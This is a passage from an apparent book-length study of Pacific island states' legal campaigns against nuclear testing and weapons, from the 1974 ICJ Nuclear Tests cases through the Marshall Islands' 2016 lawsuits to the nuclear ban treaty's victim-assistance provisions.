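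Several judges would have rejected Fiji's application to intervene anyway. In declarations attached to the International Court of Justice's *Nuclear Tests (Australia v. France), Application to Intervene* (1974), they pointed out that Fiji had neither joined the General Act nor made a declaration accepting the Court's jurisdiction. Judge Jiménez de Aréchaga thought that a state that could not have sued France should not be able to assert a right against it by intervening. Judges Dillard and Waldock replied that the Court should at least have given Fiji a hearing on the point. The rule was harsh on a new country, because Australia and New Zealand could rely on the General Act, which they had joined in 1931, when Fiji was a British colony and had no say in joining treaties.

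### Why the Court gave no ruling in 1974

On 20 December 1974 the International Court of Justice decided, by nine votes to six, that Australia's claim against France no longer had any object. It reached the same result in New Zealand's case. Australia had asked the Court to declare further atmospheric tests unlawful and to order France to stop them. In *Nuclear Tests (Australia v. France)* (1974), the majority read this application together with Australia's diplomatic notes and public statements, and concluded that Australia's purpose was to stop the tests and that a ruling on the law was only a means to that end.

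The majority then considered public statements by French leaders. On 8 June 1974 the president's office announced that France would be ready to move its tests underground after that summer's series. President Valéry Giscard d'Estaing told a press conference on 25 July that this round of atmospheric tests would be the last, and his defence minister said in October that there would be none in 1975. The judges held that a public statement can bind a government that intends to be bound, even if no other state accepts or answers it. They concluded that France had taken on a legal obligation to stop atmospheric testing, so there was no longer a dispute to decide.

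Australia's attorney-general had told the Senate in September that the French statements fell far short of a commitment and left France free to resume testing. Four of the dissenting judges argued that Australia had asked for a ruling on legality as well as an end to the tests, and that the majority had rewritten its claim. This objection has considerable merit. The judgment gave the claimants a promise that France had never described as legally binding, and spared France any finding that its tests had been illegal.

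By not ruling on the substance of the case, the Court spared Australia the embarrassment of explaining why it objected only to French fallout. Judge André Gros, who was French, wrote that Australia had disqualified itself by approving of British and American atmospheric tests and taking part in some of them. Fiji had no comparable record as an independent state.

### New Zealand's return in 1995

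France kept its promise to stop atmospheric tests, but from 1975 it exploded more than 130 nuclear devices beneath Mururoa and neighbouring Fangataufa. President François Mitterrand suspended the tests in 1992. In May 1995 France agreed to exercise "utmost restraint" in testing, according to The Lawyer's *Nuclear Testing. Timetable of Events*. A month later the new president, Jacques Chirac, announced a final series of eight underground tests.

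New Zealand could not easily bring a new case, because in January 1974 France had withdrawn from the General Act and from its declaration accepting the Court's jurisdiction. It relied on a paragraph in the 1974 judgment that allowed it to return to the Court if anything affected the judgment's "basis". In August 1995 it asked the Court to resume the old case and to stop France from testing until a proper environmental assessment had shown that no radioactive material would enter the sea.

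Australia, Samoa, Solomon Islands, the Marshall Islands and the Federated States of Micronesia all asked to join New Zealand's case. The International Court of Justice noted in *New Zealand's Request for an Examination of the Situation* (1995) that the Marshallese and Micronesian applications were identical, and similar to those from Samoa and Solomon Islands. The four island states had a better legal argument than Fiji had in 1973. The Government of the Marshall Islands' *Application for Permission to Intervene under Article 62* (1995) cited a 1990 decision in which the Court had let Nicaragua intervene without showing that it could have sued the parties itself.

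The Marshallese lawyers also relied on the Noumea Convention of 1986, a regional treaty that France had joined. It requires members to assess major projects that might affect the marine environment and to share the results. The lawyers argued that France owed this duty to every other member, and that it owed all states a duty not to spread radioactive contamination. They wanted a hearing on interim measures because this might be the only stage at which intervening could make a difference.

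France exploded the first device in its new series of tests on 5 September 1995, six days before the hearings opened. On 22 September the judges dismissed New Zealand's request by twelve votes to three, along with all five applications to intervene. The International Court of Justice's *Summary of the Order of 22 September 1995* (1995) explains that the 1974 judgment had rested on France's promise to stop atmospheric tests, so only new atmospheric tests could affect its basis. Judge Weeramantry dissented, writing that New Zealand was still complaining of radioactive contamination from French explosions in the Pacific, and that the only difference was that France now set them off underground. The majority read the old judgment reasonably, but New Zealand's request failed because of the way the judges had narrowed its claim in 1974.

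### The Treaty of Rarotonga

The South Pacific Forum (now the Pacific Islands Forum) had meanwhile tried to make law without France's participation. Its members adopted the Treaty of Rarotonga in the Cook Islands on 6 August 1985, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima. Less than a month earlier, French agents had sunk the Greenpeace ship *Rainbow Warrior* in Auckland harbour, killing a photographer, as the ship prepared to sail to Mururoa. The treaty took effect in December 1986.

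The text, in the Centre for International Law's *1985 South Pacific Nuclear Free Zone Treaty* (1985), covers an area from Australia's west coast to the edge of the Latin American nuclear-free zone. Its members promise:

- not to make, acquire or control nuclear explosive devices anywhere in the world
- to prevent anyone from stationing or testing such devices on their territory
- not to dump radioactive waste at sea in the zone, or help others to do so.

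The ban covers explosions for supposedly peaceful purposes. Members also accept international inspection of their civilian nuclear material and can take complaints about one another to a joint committee.

The exceptions owe much to Australia, a United States ally that had proposed the zone in 1983. American warships called at Australian ports, and the United States would neither confirm nor deny that a given ship carried nuclear weapons. Article 5 lets each member decide whether to admit foreign ships and aircraft. The definition of "stationing" covers storage and deployment but does not mention visits, and Article 2 preserves freedom of the seas, so a submarine armed with nuclear missiles may cross the zone. The definition of a nuclear device also excludes a missile whose warhead can be removed, so the United States could still test missiles without warheads. Australia could keep exporting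 uranium under safeguards.

The boundary was also convenient for the United States, because it leaves out the Marshall Islands and the American missile range there. It runs mostly along the equator, bending north for islands such as those of Kiribati. A Forum member outside the line can extend the zone to its own territory by joining the treaty.

Vanuatu's prime minister, Walter Lini, thought the treaty too weak and refused to sign. His country had become independent from Britain and France only in 1980, and since 1982 it had turned away American warships because their commanders would not say whether they carried nuclear weapons. Lini wanted a ban on such visits and on missile tests across the region. Vanuatu finally signed in 1995, while France was testing. By holding out for ten years it kept its reputation for firmness, but it did not get a stronger text. Australia could hardly have accepted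 one without quarrelling with the United States, as New Zealand had just done over its own refusal to admit nuclear-armed ships.

The treaty could not by itself stop French tests, because only Forum members could join it. Its drafters therefore added protocols for outside powers. *Protocol III to the South Pacific Nuclear Free Zone Treaty, Raratonga, 1986* (1986), reproduced in the International Environmental Agreements Database, commits its parties not to test anywhere in the zone. France signed only in March 1996, after it had finished testing. The United States and Britain signed at the same time, but the United States has never ratified.

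### The World Court Project

The third proceeding concerned whether nuclear weapons were legal. Harold Evans, a retired magistrate in Christchurch, New Zealand, began urging governments in 1987 to put that question to the ICJ. Three international organisations of peace campaigners, doctors and lawyers took up the idea in 1992 as the World Court Project. They collected more than three million signed declarations against nuclear weapons, but they needed governments to propose the question in a UN body.

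They started with the World Health Assembly, where health ministers from each country govern the World Health Organization (WHO). Doctors could speak with authority there about the effects of nuclear war, and the Security Council's permanent members had no veto. Hilda Lini, Vanuatu's health minister and Walter Lini's sister, was a leader in persuading other delegations. Western governments objected that the legality of weapons was outside a health agency's remit. But in May 1993 the Assembly voted, by 73 to 40 with 10 abstentions, to ask the ICJ whether a state that used nuclear weapons in war would breach its legal obligations, given the effects on health and the environment.

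Supporters had good reason to worry that the judges would accept the Western objection, so they also went to the UN General Assembly. Members of the Non-Aligned Movement, a bloc of mainly developing countries outside the Cold War alliances, introduced a resolution in 1993 but withdrew it under pressure from the United States, Britain and France. They tried again the next year and won by 78 votes to 43, with 38 abstentions. Their broader question was whether international law permitted the threat or use of nuclear weapons in any circumstance.

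The request won just under two-thirds of the votes cast for and against. If the Assembly had applied the two-thirds rule that American officials wanted in 1954, the judges would not have received its question.

### The island states' case

The hearings opened in The Hague in October 1995, while French testing was under way. Samoa, Solomon Islands and the Marshall Islands sent speakers. They argued that nobody could confine the effects of nuclear weapons to soldiers, to a battlefield or to the countries at war, so using them would break the laws of war and the duty to protect other countries' environments. In a written statement, Nauru argued that the law of neutrality, which had long forbidden warring states to march through a neutral country, must also forbid them to damage one with a weapon used elsewhere.

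Lijon Eknilang, who had been a child on Rongelap when fallout from Castle Bravo reached it in 1954, spoke as part of the Marshallese delegation. She told the judges about her seven miscarriages and about women who had given birth to what islanders called jellyfish babies, which had transparent skin and no bones. Her testimony could not establish what had caused each of these losses, but it gave the judges a first-hand account of what a single explosion had done to people living more than a hundred kilometres away.

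The nuclear-armed states answered that no treaty banned the weapons outright and that their legality depended on how a state used them. Britain gave the example of a small nuclear weapon fired at warships on the high seas, where it might kill few or no civilians.

### What the judges decided in 1996

On 8 July 1996 the judges declined the WHO's question by eleven votes to three because the legality of using nuclear weapons fell outside the agency's work. They agreed to answer the General Assembly's question and found, by eleven votes to three, no comprehensive ban on nuclear weapons in treaties or customary law. They held unanimously that any use must comply with the UN Charter's limits on force and with the laws of war.

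In their central finding, the judges concluded that the threat or use of nuclear weapons would "generally" be contrary to the laws of war, but that they could not say whether this would be lawful in an extreme case of self-defence, when a state's survival was at stake. They split seven to seven, and the president, Mohammed Bedjaoui, used his casting vote to adopt the text. But three of the seven opponents voted no because they thought nuclear weapons were unlawful in every circumstance, so ten of the fourteen judges held that using them was at least generally unlawful.

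Both sides could claim the court's 1996 advisory opinion as a victory. Campaigners could cite its finding that the threat or use of nuclear weapons would "generally" be unlawful. Nuclear-armed governments could reply that they kept their weapons for extreme cases of self-defence, on which the court had not reached a conclusion. None of these governments gave up its weapons because of the opinion.

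The judges then went beyond the question and held unanimously that states have a duty to negotiate nuclear disarmament in good faith and to conclude the negotiations (quoted by Alvarez-Jimenez in *The International Law Gaze*). The duty comes from the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which most states agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons and those that already had them agreed to negotiate disarmament. Governments had disputed whether they had to reach a result or only hold talks, and the judges said they had to reach a result. The Marshall Islands sued on the basis of this finding in 2014.

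The court also confirmed that the duty to prevent transboundary environmental harm is part of general international law. This finding drew less notice but probably mattered more for island states. New Zealand had asked the court to apply a similar principle to French fallout in 1973, but the court did not decide the question. Small states obtained the later finding through an advisory opinion, which France could not block by refusing to take part.

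### Why French testing ended

France ended its atmospheric and underground nuclear tests for somewhat different reasons, and litigation played a larger part in ending the atmospheric tests. In May 1973, days before Australia and New Zealand filed their cases, a French minister told parliament that the government would not change its programme whatever other countries said. Thirteen months later, the president's office announced that testing would move underground.

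French officials said the programme had advanced enough for underground tests to replace atmospheric ones, and they must have begun preparing for the underground tests well before the announcement. Protest had also been building. Australian unions refused to handle French ships and aircraft, and in 1973 New Zealand sent a frigate carrying a cabinet minister to the edge of the test zone. The new French president, who took office in May 1974, may also have found the change easier than his predecessor would have.

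The lawsuit probably influenced France's promise to stop atmospheric tests more than its decision to move testing underground. French embassies sent notes about the plan to both claimants in June 1974, less than a month before hearings that France was refusing to attend. France would have had little reason to send them, or to withdraw from the General Act that January, if it cared nothing for the Court. The judges then ruled that France's statement of policy was legally binding, which would have made it harder for a later French president to resume atmospheric tests.

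The promise came too late to protect people in French Polynesia, who lived closest to the explosions and had no state of their own to sue for them. In July 1974, during the last series of atmospheric tests, the wind carried fallout from one test over Tahiti, the territory's most populous island.

Litigation explains very little of what happened in 1995 and 1996, since New Zealand lost and the tests went on. Protests were much larger than in the 1970s. Rioters in Tahiti burned part of the airport after the first explosion, and shoppers in Australia, New Zealand and Europe boycotted French wine. SPREP's *Meeting Report* (1995) records that in October the members of the Noumea Convention put the tests on the agenda of a meeting in Apia, with French delegates present. In January 1996 Chirac ended the series after six tests instead of eight.

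Protesters may well have prevented the last two explosions, but Chirac had called the series final before the boycotts began. French scientists wanted its results to certify a new warhead and to rely on computer simulation afterwards, and by early 1996 he could say they had what they needed. In September 1996 France signed the global treaty banning all nuclear tests, and it later dismantled the Mururoa site, so it could not easily have resumed testing there.

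## The Marshall Islands' lawsuits against nuclear-armed states

In 1996 the ICJ found a duty to negotiate nuclear disarmament and bring the negotiations to a conclusion. By 2014 the nuclear-armed states had not begun talks on a treaty to abolish their weapons. On 24 April that year the Marshall Islands filed applications at the Court against all nine: China, France, India, Israel (which has never confirmed that it has nuclear weapons), North Korea, Pakistan, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Only three of the cases reached the judges, who dismissed them in October 2016 without deciding whether any state had broken the duty.

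### The nine applications

The duty comes from Article VI of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Britain, China, France, Russia and the United States are members, so the Marshallese could accuse them of breaking the treaty. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. For states outside the treaty, the Marshallese argued that the same duty had become customary law, which binds non-members too. They also made the customary-law claim against Britain.

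The claim under customary law was harder to prove. In 1996 the judges had written that the duty "formally" concerned the treaty's members, but their conclusions stated it without that limit. The majority never ruled on whether the duty was customary. Judge Antônio Augusto Cançado Trindade, who dissented in all three cases, accepted that it was. He pointed out that the General Assembly's yearly resolutions on the 1996 opinion call on all states to negotiate.

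The Court also needed each respondent's consent. The UN Treaty Collection's *Declarations Recognizing as Compulsory the Jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice* lists 73 states with standing declarations, but of the nine nuclear-armed states, only Britain, India and Pakistan had one in force. The Marshall Islands deposited its first declaration with the UN on 24 April 2013. Britain's declaration excluded claims by any state that had accepted the Court's jurisdiction less than twelve months earlier, which probably explains why the Marshall Islands filed exactly a year later. It invited the other six states to consent for these cases alone, but none did.

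According to the International Court of Justice's judgment in the British case, *Obligations concerning Negotiations relating to Cessation of the Nuclear Arms Race* (2016), the Marshall Islands wanted a declaration that Britain had broken its duty by failing to negotiate, by improving its nuclear weapons and planning to keep them indefinitely, and by obstructing the many states that wanted talks. It also sought an order giving Britain one year to comply, if necessary by starting negotiations itself. Campaigners wanted a public argument as much as a ruling. IALANA (2014), an international association of lawyers against nuclear arms, published material calling for a debate in "a binding, public forum with a written record".

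The Marshallese did not ask for money. Britain had never tested a bomb on their islands, and their compensation claim was against the United States, which considers the matter settled. Not asking for money also let the government present itself as acting for everyone. But speaking for everyone weakened the argument from imposed risk, which depends on an identifiable party bearing the danger. American tests had endangered the Marshallese in particular, while a nuclear war would endanger people everywhere. The judges acknowledged that the country's suffering gave it "special reasons for concern" about disarmament, but held that it had to meet the same conditions for jurisdiction as any other state.

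### What counts as a dispute

India told the Court in June 2014 that it had no jurisdiction. Britain waited until the Marshallese had filed their full written argument and then raised five objections. It argued that no dispute had existed when the case began, that reservations in the two countries' declarations excluded the claim on two separate grounds, that the judges could not rule unless the other nuclear-armed states took part, and that a judgment would have no practical effect. The majority relied only on the objection that there had been no dispute.

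A standing declaration gives the Court jurisdiction only over "legal disputes". Since 1924 judges in The Hague have defined a dispute broadly, so that two governments may be at odds over the facts, the law or their interests. In 1962 they added that one side must positively oppose the other's claim. In the Marshallese cases the majority applied this definition as follows:

1. The applicant need not have negotiated, protested formally or announced that it would sue, unless a declaration requires it.
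2. The judges look at what each government said and did, including at international meetings, and at whom it was addressing. Silence can count as opposition if an accusation called for a reply.
3. The evidence must show that the respondent was aware, or could not have been unaware, that the applicant positively opposed its views.
4. The dispute must in principle exist on the day of filing. Later statements can confirm a dispute but cannot create one.

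The awareness requirement became the most contested part of the judgments. The majority reasoned that if a lawsuit could itself create the dispute, a government would have no chance to answer a complaint before facing it in court.

### Why the Nayarit statement fell short

The Marshall Islands relied mainly on two speeches. In one, at a General Assembly meeting on nuclear disarmament in September 2013, its foreign minister urged all nuclear-armed states to "intensify efforts" to meet their responsibilities. The court's majority read this as encouragement, because the minister accused nobody of breaking the law and implied that some efforts were already under way.

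The speech at Nayarit, Mexico, on 13 February 2014 came much closer to an accusation. At a conference on the humanitarian impact of nuclear weapons, the Marshallese delegate said that "States possessing nuclear arsenals are failing to fulfil their legal obligations" and that the law required them to start and conclude negotiations immediately. The majority nevertheless found this insufficient. Britain had not attended, and the conference was about the weapons' effects rather than negotiations. The delegate had criticised all nuclear-armed states in general terms without saying what Britain had done wrong. Because British policy had not changed for years, the judges thought it especially necessary to specify which conduct was now the subject of a legal claim. They also thought such a general remark did not call for a reply, so they drew no conclusion from Britain's silence.

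Britain's absence from the Nayarit conference cannot have been decisive. India attended, according to the International Court of Justice's *Summary of the Judgment of 5 October 2016* (2016) in the Indian case, and the judges dismissed the Marshall Islands' claim against India in almost the same words.

The Marshallese lawyers also pointed to votes at the UN. In December 2013, for example, 137 states, including the Marshall Islands, voted for a resolution calling for urgent negotiations on a nuclear weapons convention, and Britain voted against it. The majority answered that such resolutions contain many proposals, so a vote alone does not show a government's position on each one. Britain's modernisation of its weapons did not help the Marshallese case either, because no Marshallese speaker had specifically complained about it. The judges added that senior British officials had visited the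 Marshall Islands before the filing and that the Marshallese government could have raised the matter with them.

### How the judges voted

Sixteen judges heard each case. They included Mohammed Bedjaoui, who had presided over the 1996 opinion and whom the Marshallese had chosen under a rule that lets a party without a judge of its own nationality appoint one. The International Court of Justice announced the results on 5 October 2016:

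| Respondent | That no dispute existed | That the case could not proceed |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 8–8, decided by the President's casting vote | 9–7 |
| India | 9–7 | 10–6 |
| Pakistan | 9–7 | 10–6 |

The Court's President, Ronny Abraham of France, had expressed reservations when it began to take a stricter view of what counts as a dispute in 2011. He wrote that he now felt bound by its decisions since then, and he used his casting vote accordingly. All six judges from nuclear-armed states voted that Britain had no dispute with the Marshall Islands, which is bound to raise suspicion. But the judges from Italy and Japan did too, and Abraham's explanation is plausible for a judge who takes precedent seriously.

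Judge Peter Tomka of Slovakia cast the extra vote to end each case. He thought there was a dispute but would have dismissed the claims for another reason. He argued that a government's willingness to disarm depends on what its rivals are willing to do, so the Court could not fairly judge one nuclear power without hearing from the rest.

### The argument over awareness

The International Court of Justice's *Summary of the Judgment of 5 October 2016* (2016) in the British case describes separate opinions in which the judges disagreed about whether awareness had ever been a legal requirement. Judge Hisashi Owada, in the majority, said it was common to the Court's earlier cases and marked the point at which a mere disagreement becomes a legal dispute. Judge Xue Hanqin wanted to discourage "surprise" litigation, which might make governments less willing to accept the Court's jurisdiction.

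Yusuf (2016), in *Dissenting opinion of Vice-President Yusuf*, wrote that in the two precedents on which the majority relied, the judges had noted as a fact whether a government was aware of the other side's position, but had not made awareness a condition. He also doubted that judges should examine the mental processes of states, "provided they do possess such cerebral qualities". He asked how an applicant could create awareness without giving some sort of notice, if notice was unnecessary.

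Judge James Crawford of Australia agreed that the new test was hard to distinguish from the notice requirement the Court had rejected. He also thought the majority had misunderstood the kind of dispute before it. States had been arguing over disarmament for decades in international meetings, and by speaking at Nayarit the Marshallese had taken one side in that argument. The Court had accepted in the 1962 South West Africa case that a dispute could develop between groups of states in this way. Judge Patrick Robinson of Jamaica added that, even under the majority's test, Britain could hardly have been unaware that the Marshallese opposed its policy.

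The dissenters make the stronger argument about precedent, and probably about the facts of the British case too. The majority was reasonably concerned about fairness to respondents, but a judge could address that by giving the respondent more time to answer. A strict test hurts small states most because they do much of their diplomacy in large meetings, where they save money by addressing everyone at once. The Marshall Islands had few embassies through which to accuse nine governments separately.

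### Why Yusuf separated Britain from India and Pakistan

Abdulqawi Yusuf of Somalia, the Court's Vice-President, was the only judge who found a dispute with Britain but none with India or Pakistan. His vote accounts for the tie in the British case. In all three cases, he rejected the awareness test and asked whether the two governments had taken opposite positions on the law before the Marshall Islands sued.

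Britain was a member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty and had voted against every yearly resolution calling for negotiations to carry out the 1996 opinion. In 2011 David Cameron, then prime minister, disagreed that immediate talks on a nuclear weapons convention were the right way to proceed. In July 2013 a minister told the House of Lords that Britain had opposed the creation of a UN working group on disarmament, had not attended its meetings and did not intend to. Yusuf thought that these statements, together with the Marshallese speech at Nayarit, showed the beginnings of a dispute, which the two sides' arguments in court had since made fully explicit.

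India, by contrast, had consistently voted for resolutions calling for a disarmament treaty, and its leaders had spoken in favour of one. Yusuf concluded that India and the Marshall Islands did not hold opposing views and that the Court therefore had nothing to settle.

His distinction fits the evidence better than the majority's near-identical treatment of the three cases. But he is generous to India, which supports disarmament at the United Nations while enlarging its arsenal, and the Marshall Islands had complained about India's conduct as well as its stated positions.

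### Whether a diplomatic note would have helped

A note to each government before filing would almost certainly have prevented the defect for which the judges dismissed the cases. Bedjaoui wrote that the Marshallese needed only to send Britain a few lines opposing its nuclear policy, and could then file again. Judge Dalveer Bhandari of India, who voted with the majority, agreed that they could easily make Britain aware of the dispute by giving notice. He thought the court should therefore have dealt with Britain's other objections at once. Owada, more cautiously, said that a new application might escape the same objection.

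A later case supports this view. In October 2019 The Gambia sent Myanmar a note accusing it of breaching the Genocide Convention, and it sued a month later. Myanmar argued that no dispute had existed, but the judges rejected this in 2022. They relied on the note, Myanmar's failure to answer it, speeches at the UN and reports by UN investigators.

Sending a diplomatic note before suing would not necessarily have won the Marshallese cases, because the judges had yet to rule on Britain's other objections. Judge Tomka would still have dismissed the claims because the other nuclear powers were absent from the proceedings. Judge Xue doubted that a collective failure to disarm could be split into disputes between pairs of states. With those two votes and a few more, Britain could have won on the absence of the other nuclear powers instead.

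Tomka pointed out that notice also carries a danger, because a government that learns of a coming lawsuit can change its declaration, and the Court may lose jurisdiction before the claimant files. The UK government's *United Kingdom Treaty Action Bulletin for January 2015* (2015) records that Britain replaced its declaration while the Marshallese case was pending. The new declaration excluded any claim substantially the same as one already submitted to the Court. It came too late to affect the pending case, but it gave Britain an objection to a second case that no diplomatic note could overcome. A broader exception made in March 2014 could have prevented the first case. A short, specific note a few weeks before filing, like The Gambia's, would probably have been the best compromise.

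### The lawsuit in the United States

The Marshall Islands also sued the United States in a federal court in California on the same day it filed its cases at the International Court of Justice (ICJ). The federal suit did not require US consent to the ICJ's jurisdiction. IALANA's campaign material stressed that the US Constitution makes treaties part of the supreme law of the land, and the lawyers argued that an American judge could therefore enforce Article VI of the Non-Proliferation Treaty against the US government.

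The trial judge dismissed the suit in February 2015, and an appeals court upheld the dismissal in July 2017. It held that American courts cannot enforce Article VI without further legislation, and that the Constitution leaves decisions about negotiating with foreign powers to the president and Congress. The United States was the only one of the nine governments that had tested weapons on Marshallese land, but it never had to defend its disarmament record in either court.

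### Britain narrows its acceptance of the Court's jurisdiction

Bedjaoui had warned that the judgment might encourage Britain to withdraw its acceptance of the Court's jurisdiction. In February 2017, less than five months later, Britain kept its declaration, including the exclusion of repeat claims, but added new exceptions. The text in the International Court of Justice's *United Kingdom of Great Britain and Northern Ireland* now also excludes:

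- claims of which Britain has not had at least six months' written notice, including notice of an intention to sue
- claims connected with nuclear disarmament or nuclear weapons, unless all the other nuclear-armed members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty take part in the case.

Duncan's (2017) written statement to Parliament, *International Court of Justice*, linked the amendment directly to the Marshallese case. The British government had argued in The Hague that a claimant must give notice, but the judges had disagreed. Britain's amended declaration made notice a requirement.

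Alan Duncan, the Foreign Office minister responsible, said that Britain's conduct on disarmament could not "meaningfully be judged in isolation", the Australian magazine Inside Story reported. Tomka had reasoned in much the same way, and the point has some force, since no country can negotiate alone. But the exception covers far more than negotiations, including acts that one government can carry out by itself. *UK revokes ICJ jurisdiction over its nuclear weapons*, by BASIC, a London research group on nuclear policy, notes that the exception would apply even if Britain fired a nuclear weapon at a state that had none. China, France, Russia and the United States do not accept the Court's general jurisdiction, so Britain can be confident that they will not all appear.

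The Marshall Islands did not sue Britain again. Britain's exclusion of repeat claims would probably have defeated a second suit even before February 2017, and the exception it added then blocks almost any claim about nuclear weapons, whichever country brings it.

### Gains and costs for the country and for Tony de Brum

Tony de Brum, the foreign minister who brought the cases, had seen the flash of Castle Bravo as a nine-year-old on Likiep Atoll. He was also one of the best-known island negotiators on climate change. In 2015 he and the people of the Marshall Islands shared the Right Livelihood Award, a Swedish prize, for taking the nuclear powers to court. He lost his seat in parliament that November, though there is no evidence that the lawsuits were the reason. He argued the case against Britain at the hearings in March 2016. He died in August 2017.

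The lawsuits probably cost the country little, because many of its lawyers worked without pay. The greater burden may have been the demand on the attention of a very small foreign ministry. The United States does not seem to have retaliated, at least openly, and in 2023 it agreed to more generous terms in the Compact than the Marshallese had received before.

Phon van den Biesen, the Dutch lawyer who led the Marshallese case with de Brum, told Beyond Nuclear (2016), an American campaign group, that the outcome of the British case was "very disappointing", but that he was pleased the Court had recited the duty to negotiate and that half the judges had found jurisdiction. The recital did not strengthen the duty, and no respondent started disarmament negotiations because of the lawsuits. Two rule changes that followed, the awareness test and Britain's new exceptions, made it harder for a small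 state to sue.

A country can gain moral standing from a case it loses, because people remember who sued and why. Evidence that this happened would be that other governments treated the Marshallese differently after the lawsuits, for example by inviting them to draft disarmament resolutions more often or by citing the lawsuits when explaining a vote. Kiribati would be a useful comparison because it is also a small Pacific state with a history of nuclear testing, by Britain and the United States, but it did not sue. If the Marshallese gained influence on disarmament after 2014 and Kiribati did not, the lawsuits would be a likely reason.

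The lawsuits probably raised the Marshall Islands' standing among disarmament campaigners, but may have done little for it among governments. The prizes are evidence only of campaigners' admiration. The Human Rights Council's 2022 resolution concerned the damage from American tests, which the islanders had been raising at the UN since 1954, so the lawsuits may not explain it. De Brum's prominence owed at least as much to his work on climate change. Britain's amendment is the best evidence that a powerful government took the lawsuits seriously, but it shows more concern about being sued again than respect for the Marshallese.

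### Suing compared with requesting an opinion

Suing appealed to the Marshallese mainly because they could do it alone. The advisory opinion of 1996 had required a majority in the General Assembly, which campaigners took years to find. In 2014 the Marshall Islands chose its own question and accused particular countries of breaking the law. If it had won its case against Britain, Britain would have been under a binding order to pursue disarmament negotiations.

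The Marshall Islands had to meet conditions that do not apply to a request for an advisory opinion. Six of the nine nuclear-armed states did not consent to the International Court of Justice's jurisdiction, and the Court dismissed the cases against the other three because it found no dispute. The UN General Assembly can ask the Court what the law is without a respondent's consent or a dispute. Judges Tomka and Xue were troubled by the absence of other nuclear powers from the proceedings. That absence matters less in advisory proceedings, where any state may present its views and the judges need not decide whether a particular country has broken its obligations.

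Powerful states can also protect themselves from lawsuits more easily than from requests for advisory opinions. France left the Court's jurisdiction in 1974 and Britain narrowed its consent in 2017, and neither needed anyone's agreement. To stop a request for an opinion, a government has to persuade enough other members of the Assembly to vote against it. A small state that can win such a vote will usually achieve more with an opinion than with a lawsuit, unless it needs a binding order against a particular government that has accepted the Court's jurisdiction.

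## The nuclear ban treaty and its Pacific supporters

States can write a treaty among themselves without the nuclear powers' consent, whereas a government that sues a nuclear power needs it. On 7 July 2017 a UN conference adopted the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (TPNW) by 122 votes to one, with the Netherlands voting against and Singapore abstaining. All nine nuclear-armed states stayed away from the talks, as did nearly all the allies they protect. Most Pacific island states have since joined the treaty, but the Marshall Islands has not.

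### How the humanitarian conferences led to a treaty

For decades governments treated nuclear weapons mainly as a question of security between the states that owned them. Diplomats discussed missile numbers and whether each side could deter the other, and a country with neither nuclear weapons nor a nuclear-armed ally had little to add. In 2010 the International Committee of the Red Cross began asking instead what a nuclear explosion would do to people and who could help them afterwards.

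Three governments then held conferences on that question. Norway held the first in Oslo in March 2013, with 127 states. Mexico held the second at Nayarit in February 2014, where the Marshallese delegate made the speech that the ICJ later found too vague to create a legal dispute. Austria held the third in Vienna that December, with 158 states. The Oslo conference concluded that no government or aid agency could cope properly with the casualties of a nuclear explosion. Researchers also presented studies estimating that smoke from cities burning in a nuclear war between India and Pakistan could cool the climate, ruin harvests far away and put as many as two billion people at risk of famine.

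These findings gave every country an interest in the subject and meant that the argument about imposed risk applied to most of the world. Defenders of nuclear deterrence make the serious reply that the weapons have prevented another world war and so benefit even the countries they endanger. If so, the risk might pass Hansson's test. But nobody can prove that deterrence kept the peace, and countries outside the nuclear alliances never agreed to accept the risk in return for this benefit.

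Medium-sized states did most of the diplomatic work. Austria drafted a pledge in Vienna to "stigmatise, prohibit, and eliminate" nuclear weapons, which 127 states endorsed. Austria, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, Nigeria and South Africa then formed the core group for the General Assembly resolution that opened negotiations. Elayne Whyte Gómez, a Costa Rican ambassador, chaired the talks. The Red Cross movement lent its medical authority. The International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN), a coalition that began in Australia in 2007, lobbied governments and brought survivors to meet them. ICAN won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2017.

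Pacific states supplied votes, testimony and some early drafting. In 2016 Fiji, Nauru, Palau, Samoa and Tuvalu gave a UN working group a list of possible provisions for a ban, while many larger countries were still debating whether to seek one. Abacca Anjain-Maddison, a Marshallese campaigner, spoke in New York on the day the treaty was adopted. People from the test sites could describe what had already happened to them, which gave them a moral standing that Austrian or Mexican diplomats lacked.

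The supporters also chose their forum carefully. The Conference on Disarmament in Geneva works by consensus and had not produced a treaty since 1996. In the General Assembly, 113 states outvoted 35 in December 2016 and opened talks in which no country held a veto. The nuclear powers couldn't block the text, but they had no reason to accept it. As in 1954, American officials were worried about a document that could not bind their government. Before an earlier vote that autumn, the United States urged its NATO allies to oppose the resolution rather than abstain, and warned that a ban could interfere with its ability to defend them.

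### Who must help the victims

Members promise never to develop, test, produce, acquire, possess, stockpile, use or threaten to use nuclear weapons, according to the United Nations' *States Parties to Treaty on Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons*. They also may not host another country's nuclear weapons or help anyone do what the treaty forbids. A nuclear-armed state can join before it has disarmed, though none has done so. Under Article 4, which the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026) reproduces, it would have 60 days to submit a binding, time-limited plan for the verified and irreversible elimination of its nuclear weapons programme. In 2022 the members set a ten-year limit for destroying the weapons.

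Articles 6 and 7 deal with harm from past explosions, and they divide the work as follows:

- An affected member must provide medical, psychological, social and economic help to victims under its jurisdiction.
- It must also take measures towards cleaning up contaminated areas there.
- Other members that are in a position to do so must give it technical, material and financial help.
- A member that has itself used or tested nuclear weapons has a responsibility to provide adequate assistance.

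The treaty's duty on states that tested nuclear weapons has had no effect so far, because none of them has joined. Kiribati is bound by the treaty to look after the victims of British and American tests, while Britain and the United States have no obligations under it. This departs from the argument from imposed risk, under which whoever created the danger is responsible for remedying it.

The drafters had practical reasons for putting the first duty to help victims on the country where those victims live. Only that country can run hospitals or fence off land there, and the treaties on landmines and cluster bombs had already assigned the duty in the same way. If the drafters had waited for the testing states to join, survivors would have received nothing in the meantime. Article 6 also leaves other countries' existing obligations unchanged.

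### The trust fund

Kiribati and Kazakhstan have led the work on these articles since 2022. Both have a history of nuclear testing, with 33 tests on the island of Kiritimati between 1957 and 1962 and 456 in Kazakhstan between 1949 and 1989, according to the United Nations' *Report of the Co-Chairs of the informal working group* (2025). Their main proposal is an international trust fund to pay for medical care, studies of contamination and safe storage of radioactive waste.

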